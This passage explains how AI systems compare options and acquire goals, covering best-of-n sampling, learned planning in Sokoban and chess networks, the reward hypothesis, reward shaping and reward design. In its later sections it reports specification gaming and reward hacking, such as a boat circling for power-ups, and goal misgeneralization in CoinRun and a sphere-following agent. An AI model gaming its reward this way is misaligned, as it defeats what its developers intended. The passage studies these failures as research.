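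Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes LeCun's proposal to build a whole agent on this principle. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor module proposes a sequence of actions. A world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores them by the agent's "discomfort". The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total. The agent carries out only the first action before it plans again.

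The cost has two parts, an intrinsic cost and a critic. The intrinsic cost covers things like damage to the agent or breaking a coded rule, and training cannot change it. The critic is a trained network that predicts the intrinsic cost further into the future. Because every module is differentiable, the actor could find a plan by using gradient descent to adjust the planned actions instead of the parameters.

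This agent would compare its options by their predicted intrinsic cost every time it acted, so it would be natural to call a low intrinsic cost its goal. But if the critic underestimated the cost of some unusual plan, the actor would tend to find that plan, because it searches for plans with a low predicted cost. Meta AI listed training the critic among the unsolved problems. LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at a startup called AMI, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

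### Picking the best of several answers

Developers can add a comparison step to a language model without using a world model or a search tree. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws $n$ answers to the same question, a scorer such as a reward model rates them, and the program returns the highest-rated one. The language model's parameters stay the same.

Suppose each answer is right with probability 0.2 and the scorer is perfect. The program then fails only if all $n$ answers are wrong, so it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^n$. With 8 answers, this is 83%.

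Suppose one answer in a hundred is wrong but so neatly laid out that the scorer rates it above any right answer. The program then returns a right answer only if the sample contains at least one right answer and none of these overrated ones. The probability of this is $0.99^n - 0.79^n$.

| Answers sampled | Right, with a perfect scorer | Right, with the flawed scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
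| 4 | 59% | 57% |
| 8 | 83% | 77% |
| 16 | 97% | 83% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 53% |
| 512 | almost 100% | 0.6% |

A developer who checked the scorer on a few dozen typical answers might never see the problem, but a sample of 512 almost certainly contains an overrated answer, and the program will pick it. The average rating of the chosen answers keeps rising as the sample grows.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the average true quality of the selected answer changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. It describes the rise and fall as inevitable, but its theorem also allows steady improvement or steady decline, depending on how the scorer's errors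 are distributed. One remedy is to select less strictly, for example by choosing each answer with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and a smaller $\lambda$ makes selection less strict. To find the best setting, developers need some answers whose true quality they know.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the effect in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They drew up to 512 answers per question from a language model with 3 billion parameters and checked the selected answers against the known solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues explain that a reward model is reliable only on answers like those in its training data. Larger samples contain more unusual answers, some of which score well because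 of formatting or other superficial features.

To fix this, they trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from the reward model's score. Accuracy on GSM8K at 512 answers rose to 81.1%. But they also tried ignoring the reward model's score and picking the answer with the smallest error. This gave 80.3% on GSM8K and 22.1% on the BIG-Bench tasks, twice the combined method's 11.0%. This reward model evidently scored reasoning poorly, so a better one might allow larger samples before accuracy falls.

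Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measured success differently, by how often the selected answer wins a pairwise comparison. Ordinary best-of-n was still vulnerable to the problem under this measure, but they give a variant that provably isn't.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) notes that most search methods for language models assume exact access to the reward they maximise and don't allow for a mismatch between that reward and real performance. This mismatch is less of a problem for chess engines because the rules determine who has won.

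Best-of-n changes what the whole system steers towards without changing the language model, which writes each answer as it would if the answers weren't going to be compared. If a developer replaced the reward model with one that scores short answers higher, users would immediately get shorter answers from the same language model.

### Planning without a search program

In all the systems above, people wrote the program that compares the options. Training might also produce a network that does something similar by itself. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

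*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play Sokoban by RL, without a search program or a separate world model. The network runs three rounds of computation before each move and keeps a memory between moves. The paper examines whether it forms possible plans, evaluates their consequences and acts on the result.

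They first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations (the numbers it computes along the way). For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. The probes predicted this far better from the network's activations than from the raw board. Across the whole board, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

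The researchers then made the agent wait for five steps at the start of each level. The routes became more accurate over the extra rounds of computation. In some levels, a short but blocked route appeared first and a longer, workable one replaced it.

Finally, they tried to change the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probes' patterns for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one, to get the agent to solve the level by the long route. This worked in 90% to 99% of the walking levels, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% of the pushing levels. Patterns from untrained probes succeeded in 4% to 34%. So the network uses these plans when it acts. The evidence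 that it evaluates them was weaker, since it came mostly from individual examples.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), fills much of that gap by examining the weights of a similar network. They found channels (grids of numbers with one entry per square) that store planned moves in a particular direction. The network starts routes at both the boxes and the targets and extends them a few squares per round. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

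When the researchers erased the memory in the 59 channels that store routes, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4.

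Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the strength of a route works like a learned value function. If so, the network compares routes by a measure that differs from the training reward, though the two usually favour the same route. The reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, which favours short routes, but the strength of a route doesn't depend on its length. Short routes usually win because their two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

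The evidence from chess is less complete. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested Leela's network without its search program on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. They replaced the activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly different position. Doing this in one layer, on the square where the player's second move would land, cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13% on average. Replacing the activations on the most important other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square altered in the different position, cut it to about 37%. A probe also identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

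The network thus uses information about a future move, but it might do so for only one line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs of look-ahead along several alternative lines, and of information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

The network can find the right move by looking ahead, and contain a good estimate of how it compares with the alternatives, yet still choose on some other basis. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Yet when the researchers used the value head to evaluate the positions after the two moves, it rated the right move higher in 97.0% of cases. The policy head chooses in a single pass, without access to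 those evaluations. The search program has access to them, and with enough search the full engine finds the right moves. A search run with the original training settings spent an average of 93.1% of its tries on the right move, so the training objective doesn't explain these errors either. When the researchers shifted the network's activations away from caution, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

### Expected success inside language models

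Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar estimates in language models. They trained a probe to predict, from a model's activations, whether it would answer a question correctly. Before the model had written anything, less than 1% of the neurons (single numbers among the activations) in a layer gave about as good a prediction as the whole layer. They call these value neurons.

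The probe's predictions were modestly accurate. Given one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong, the probe rated the first higher 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Guessing would give 50%, and using only the length of the question gave 62%. Predictions made at the end of the answer were more accurate, mostly above 80%.

When Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero, a model's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers they tried. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 74.6%. Removing value neurons barely changed accuracy on factual questions, though this was tested on only one layer. The neurons therefore affect the output, at least in problems that require reasoning.

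It is less clear that these neurons affect the model by estimating its success. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, partly because some of the chosen neurons may have unusually large activations, and removing those could disrupt a model whatever they represent. A better test would be to lower or raise the estimate and see whether the model abandons a good approach or persists with a bad one.

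They also found neurons that follow changes in expected success from one paragraph to the next. At each paragraph, they had a model write four continuations and used a probe on these neurons to select one. Averaged over three models, accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random selection. Selecting by the model's own estimate of whether a continuation was correct gave 67.3%. The neurons therefore carry information that helps in choosing a continuation, but the researchers' program made the comparison, as in best-of-n.

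Language models can also compare options in writing. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often try an approach, check it and switch to another. A model asked for a median function might write one, work through the list 1, 2, 3 and 4, find that the function returns 2 instead of 2.5, and correct it. Here the model itself generates the options, tests them and chooses between them. It could still be judging them either by whether the function works or by whether a grader would approve it.

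| System | Who scores | When | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | Training software | In training | Known labels |
| Policy network | A grader or the environment | In training; sometimes also inside the network before it acts | The reward function in training; a learned standard inside the network |
| Search agent | A search program with a value network or cost module | Before each action, and often in training too | The predicted result, cost or distance from a target |
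| Language model with an external scorer | A reward model or automatic checker | After the model writes several answers and before the program returns one | The scorer's estimate of quality, or a known solution |
| Reasoning model | A grader in training; the model itself in use | In training, and while the model writes its working | The grader's standard in training; in use, whatever standard the model applies |

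## Can every goal be written as a reward function?

To train a system with RL, developers have to express what they want as a reward function. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed that this is always possible. According to his reward hypothesis, whatever we mean by a goal or a purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of a number that an agent receives over time.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, explain the appeal of using a numerical reward to give an agent a goal. If the designer built a goal into the agent, the agent would have only that goal. Describing the goal in words doesn't work even with a dog or a cat, but a reward signal needs no language. In a narrow sense, the agent's goal is fixed, since it is always to get more reward. In a broader sense, the goal is whatever earns the reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle,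 and the designer can change that.

The hypothesis concerns what a reward function can express. It could be true even if training never produced a system that pursued its reward.

### From utility to reward

The hypothesis resembles a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved in the 1940s. If someone's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, set out below, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

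*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies this theorem to agents. It treats a goal as a ranking of histories and of gambles between histories, where a history is everything an agent has observed and done, in order. If the ranking meets the four conditions, every history has a utility. The reward at each step can then be the change in utility. Suppose a coding model's history has a utility of 0 at the start, 0.3 once the model has drafted a program, and 1 once the program works. The rewards are 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 1.

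However, a reward defined like this can depend on everything that happened before, so calculating it may require a complete record. RL algorithms usually assume a Markov reward function, which depends only on the latest step: the state (the agent's current situation), the action and sometimes the state that follows. It is much less obvious that every goal can be written as a Markov reward function.

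### A task with no Markov reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward function for a learner, Bob. Alice might think of the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. The paper proves that each of these kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward function can capture.

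For example, suppose a coding model edits two files, one after the other, and can indent each with tabs or with spaces. Alice doesn't mind which it uses, as long as the files match. The model sees only the file it is working on, and its choice in the first file doesn't change what it sees in the second.

Call tabs $a$ and spaces $b$. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for each choice in the first and second file, and let $V(a,b)$ be the return for using tabs in the first file and spaces in the second. Then $V(a,b) = r_1(a) + \gamma r_2(b)$, and similarly for the other three policies. Adding up the two policies that Alice likes gives

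$$V(a,a) + V(b,b) = r_1(a) + r_1(b) + \gamma\,[r_2(a) + r_2(b)] = V(a,b) + V(b,a)$$

If both matching policies had a higher return than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are equal, so no such reward function exists. With $\gamma = 1$, Alice might give 3 for tabs and 2 for spaces in the first file, and 1 for tabs and 4 for spaces in the second. The matching policies then have returns of 4 and 6, and the mixed ones have returns of 7 and 3. Both pairs add up to 10, and the two sums would still be equal if she chose other numbers.

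The same proof works if the model goes back and forth between the files. We only have to replace 1 and $\gamma$ with the expected discounted number of visits to each file, which is the same for every policy because the model's choices don't affect which file comes next.

Alice can still get matching files by rewarding tabs in both. But this reward function makes spaces in both files the worst policy, though Alice thinks it is just as good as tabs in both. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) explain in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that this can matter because training often fails to find the best policy, so a reward function is more useful if it also ranks the other policies correctly.

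In Abel and colleagues' own example, the agent instead has to choose a different action in each of two states. Another example is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state is only the current square. Such tasks are not especially rare. When they generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, some sets had no suitable reward function in nearly every setting they tried. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a reward function or reports that none exists. But a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments without having one that works in both, so Alice may need to know which environment Bob will be working in.

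Memory solves the problem with the files. If the state in the second file includes a record of the choice in the first, Alice can give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Both matching policies then earn $\gamma$ and both mixed ones earn 0. The proof no longer applies, because the first choice now affects the next state. On the grid, remembering the first direction is enough. Language models usually have this kind of memory already, since their state is the whole text so far. A grader that sees both finished files can check that they match.

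However, adding memory makes learning harder. Remembering 20 yes-or-no choices multiplies the number of possible states by about a million, and a learner can't try them all. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective. These included reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward function, and logical formulas about a whole run, such as "reach the goal and never touch the fire". The researchers found none that could express everything the others could and was also easy to train on.

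### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues showed that, on their reading of the hypothesis, a goal has a Markov reward function if and only if it meets five axioms. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and Bowling and colleagues added the fifth.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Promote happiness and justice, with no view on how they compare |
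| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea |
| Independence | If A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds | Earn as much as possible while keeping average complaints under a limit |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Save time, but never at any risk of a crash |
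| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference in their utility by a factor between 0 and 1 | Indent both files the same way |

Some ordinary business targets violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible with an average of at most one complaint a day. Plan A earns \$500 a day with no complaints, and plan B earns \$900 with two. The company prefers A, because B breaks the limit. If the company instead tosses a coin each morning and leaves its taxis in the garage on tails, plan B averages \$450 and one complaint a day, which is within the limit, and plan A averages \$250. The company now prefers B, although the coin toss is the same for both plans. A reward function could subtract a fixed amount for each complaint, but that is a different goal from staying within a limit.

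Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to independence because of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer \$1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet they also prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of \$1 million removed from both options, so independence requires the same answer to both. One can see these choices as a mistake, or as a reasonable wish for certainty that no expected sum of rewards can express. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality in general by distinguishing people's goals from how they pursue them.

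Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Someone who will not accept any risk of a crash prefers a slow trip to a fast one with a tiny chance of crashing, and prefers the fast one only when the chance is exactly zero. No level of risk makes the two equally good, which violates continuity. A reward function has to assign a finite number to the crash. If a fast trip gets 1 more than a slow one and a crash subtracts a million, the best policy accepts a risk of up to about one in a million to save time. For taxis, this is not a strong objection to reward functions, since every trip carries some risk of a crash and a taxi that accepted none could never drive.

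The fifth axiom is what makes the reward Markov. Let $u(h)$ be the utility of a history $h$, and let $t \cdot h$ be the same history with a step $t$ added at the front. Bowling and colleagues prove that, under all five axioms,

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The reward $r(t)$ and the discount $\gamma(t)$ depend only on the step. Applying the formula repeatedly to the rest of the history gives the familiar discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

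The formula also shows why it can't represent Alice's preferences about the two files. The first step adds the same $r(t)$ to both possible futures and multiplies their utilities by the same factor, which is never negative. It can therefore shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. But Alice's preference does reverse, because she wants the second file to use tabs if the first does, and spaces if the first uses spaces.

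Some attitudes to risk cause the same problem. In one of Bowling and colleagues' examples, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5, with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. If the designer scores each policy by its average total minus more than twice the variance, the second policy scores higher, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first number. Adding that number to the state solves the problem, as it did for the files.

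### Is one number enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a stronger claim than the reward hypothesis, proposing that intelligence itself "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". For example, an agent might get a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand the tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. Perception, language and social skills would develop because they bring in more pebbles, and many other rewards would produce similar abilities.

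Silver and colleagues point out that the two claims are independent, since pebble collecting might produce intelligence even if some other goals had no reward function. Their best evidence comes from programs like AlphaZero, which discovered new openings and strategies from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They don't guarantee that this would work as well in richer environments. Language models fit the claim less neatly than AlphaZero, because they learn a great deal by predicting text before RL begins.

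Critics reply that a single number is not enough, because people and animals pursue several things at once. Silver and colleagues had already argued that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. But weighted sums miss some reasonable compromises. Suppose one route scores 10 for comfort and 0 for speed, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. The third always gets a weighted average of 4, while the better of the other two gets at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the compromise. A designer could instead reward the lower of the two scores, which is still a single number and selects the third route. However, if the comfort and speed scores add up over a long trip, the lower of the two totals isn't the sum of a reward for each step, so the reward function again needs a memory.

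The critics' more practical point is that priorities can change. If the price of fuel rises, a car trained on one combined score has to be retrained with new weights. A car that learned about time, comfort, safety and fuel separately, and prepared policies for different weights, could switch policies at once. It would still need some rule for choosing when these objectives conflict, so separate rewards only postpone the decision about weights.

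Developers often make such decisions. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), researchers trained language models to search for information and scored both the final answer and the progress of the searches from 0 to 1. The total reward was the answer score plus 0.25 times the search score. A perfect answer therefore always scores higher than a worthless one. But an answer that scores 0.8 after perfect searches gets 1.05 in total, more than a perfect answer with no credit for searching. The researchers chose the weight after checking how different values would change the ranking of saved attempts. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't tell us how much a good search is worth.

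Sometimes there may be no right weight. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan use this possibility to question completeness, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang. Happiness and justice may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. A walk on the beach and a breakfast may be incommensurable, meaning that their value can't be measured in a common unit. A reward function gives each option a number, so it has to treat one as better or the two as equal.

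Two careers can be hard to rank without being equal in value. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in one should settle the choice, and often it doesn't.

A defender of the hypothesis can answer that an agent has to do something even when values conflict. The designer can choose any complete ranking that agrees with the preferences they have, and write a reward function for it. The resulting behaviour would never go against the designer's preferences. I think this is a good reply if we only want a reward function for training, but a weaker one if the hypothesis is about what we mean by goals. The complete ranking includes preferences the designer never had, and a trained system might act on them in situations the designer never considered. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask researchers to notice what they give up when they write a reward function and to consider other ways of describing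 goals, but they don't reject the hypothesis altogether.

### Many reward functions for the same behaviour

When a goal does have a reward function, it has more than one. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a much larger family in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They were interested in reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to help a system learn faster. Their method gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

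$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back. Over a whole task, from the first state $s_0$ to the last state $s_T$, nearly all the extra terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of 0, the total extra reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

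Suppose a coding model starts with an empty file. It can write a draft or hand in the empty file for a reward of 0. Once it has a draft, it can fix the draft and hand it in for a reward of 1, or delete it and start again. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and give the draft a potential of 0.5 and every other state a potential of 0. Writing the draft then earns $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, deleting it loses 0.5, and fixing it and handing it in earns $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. A less careful developer might instead give a bonus of 0.5 for each draft.

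| Behaviour | Original return | With shaping | With a plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a draft, then fix it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Hand in the empty file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write and delete drafts forever | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |

With the plain bonus, the best policy is to write and delete drafts forever. Shaping keeps the original best policy and gives the model useful feedback after its first step.

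This makes it hard to call one reward function "the" goal of a system. Someone who read the shaped function might conclude that the model likes drafts and dislikes deleting them, while someone who read the original would conclude that it cares only about the finished program. A perfectly trained model would behave the same way under either function, so we can't tell from its behaviour who is right. In the extreme case, where the reward is always 0, every policy is optimal.

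Bowling and colleagues instead find that the reward function is unique apart from its scale, because they start from much more information. Their reward function must match the designer's ranking of every possible history, including unfinished ones, and shaping changes that ranking. The original function gives 0 both to a history that stops after a draft and to one that ends with an empty file, while the shaped function gives 0.45 to the first. A designer can answer questions about such cases, as Frisch hoped politicians would. When we know only a system's behaviour, many reward functions remain possible.

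This might not trouble Sutton. As Matuschak summarises his view in *Rich Sutton*, a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps an observer understand its behaviour. Two reward functions could then both be good descriptions of the same system. But this gives us no reason to think either function is represented inside the system.

### How experts write reward functions

The theorems assume that Alice knows what she wants and makes no mistakes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well people design reward functions in practice. They recruited 30 people with RL experience, mostly PhD students, and gave each an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty.

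The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants wrote a reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. They received \$40, plus \$10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

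The experts had four numbers to choose, and a correct answer was to give 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is. Every algorithm on offer could learn from this, yet 97% of the participants added something, usually to encourage drinking. The researchers then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether it achieved the highest possible true score. This was true for 83% of the reward functions when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

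Most of the errors arose because participants rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards, although an RL algorithm adds rewards up over time. In their comments, 83% of participants described doing this. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The ranking is reasonable, but the agent can collect 0.3 again and again by standing at the water, while a trip to the food risks a series of −1s on the way back, so the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

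Only 30% of participants mentioned this problem, and noticing it wasn't always enough to avoid it. One participant warned that an agent would collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food, then submitted a function that gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. The function failed when the food and water were in opposite corners. Much of the research on specification gaming studies systems that learn to exploit such errors.

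Booth and colleagues also found that people fit their reward functions to a particular algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, an agent stayed fed for about 138,000 of a million training steps with the rejected function, compared with about 1,000 with the submitted one.

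A larger computer experiment suggests why choosing a reward function by trial and error can mislead. Researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. When they changed the learning algorithm's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order. A reward function that produces good behaviour may therefore only suit the algorithm, so its success is weak evidence that it describes the task correctly.

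The study used only one toy problem and gave participants only an hour. But participants knew the true score exactly, unlike developers of a chatbot or a household robot. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one tuned to help a particular algorithm learn. In their survey of 24 RL practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

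## Why can a system trained on one reward learn a different goal?

Training can produce an unwanted goal in two ways. The reward function may fail to capture what the designers want, so that a system scores well by doing the wrong thing. Or the reward function may be right, but pursuing any of several goals earns the same reward in training, and the system learns one the designers didn't intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen to the same system.

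### When the reward is wrong

Specification gaming means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI researchers described a well-known case from a boat-racing video game in 2016. As Skalse, Howe and colleagues recount in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, the boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. This resembles the coding model with a bonus for every draft, whose best policy was to write and delete drafts forever.

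Skalse and colleagues ask when this can't happen. Call the reward function used in training the proxy, and the one that describes what the designers want the true reward. Let $J$ be a policy's expected return. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

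If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy return can never lower the true one.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. The kitchen adds nothing to the score, but it is worth no more than either of the other rooms, so a higher score never means a worse result for the owner.

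This changes if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 from both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time gets 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 from the true reward. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy, although the owner prefers the second.

The main theorem shows that this is normal. It assumes Markov reward functions and an environment with finitely many states and actions. If every policy is available, including random ones, a pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on expected return being a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy earns it. Unless two such sums always rise and fall together, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The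 result still holds when only policies nearly optimal for the proxy are considered, because they can still vary a little in every direction.

The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random. As long as the policies don't all behave alike, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently without ranking them all equally. Reward shaping is safe even when every policy is available, because it doesn't change the ranking.

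The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training is unlikely to find either one. Some of these pairs are harmless because the policy that is better for people scores badly on the proxy, so training would never lead to it. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They conclude that developers who use an imperfect reward have to limit either the available policies or how hard training optimises. One purpose of the penalty for drifting from the starting model is to impose such a limit.

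### When the reward is right

Goal misgeneralization can happen without any mistake in the reward function. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

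They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The reward function had been correct in every training level, but going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a policy that moves and jumps to the right at random. A randomly placed coin is often in the agent's path, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it avoided more hazards. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested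 whether their agent was seeking the coin by making the coin invisible, and the agent's reward hardly changed.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in the test, and a higher percentage helped further. In the version by Shah and colleagues, placing the coin at random within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to learn to get coins anywhere.

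It is harder to say exactly what the original agent was pursuing. It might have been heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues gave it a wall it could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the estimate from the network's value head was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. The policy and the value head had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin within a single network.

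Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It gained reward for a correct sphere and lost reward for a wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always used a wrong order. The agent kept following it, losing more and more reward, and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. At least in this agent, training on a reward had not produced a tendency to look for whatever currently earned reward.

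The researchers count a failure in a new situation as goal misgeneralization only if the system is still capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits some other goal. When they turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of ability. They add that a system needn't represent the other goal or have any "desire" to pursue it. Their definition is therefore about behaviour, and CoinRun alone can't show that the agent wanted to go right.

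### How much variety is enough?

The 2% figure in CoinRun doesn't carry over to other tasks. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. The mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a task with keys and chests, but only 1% in a task with cheese and a dish.

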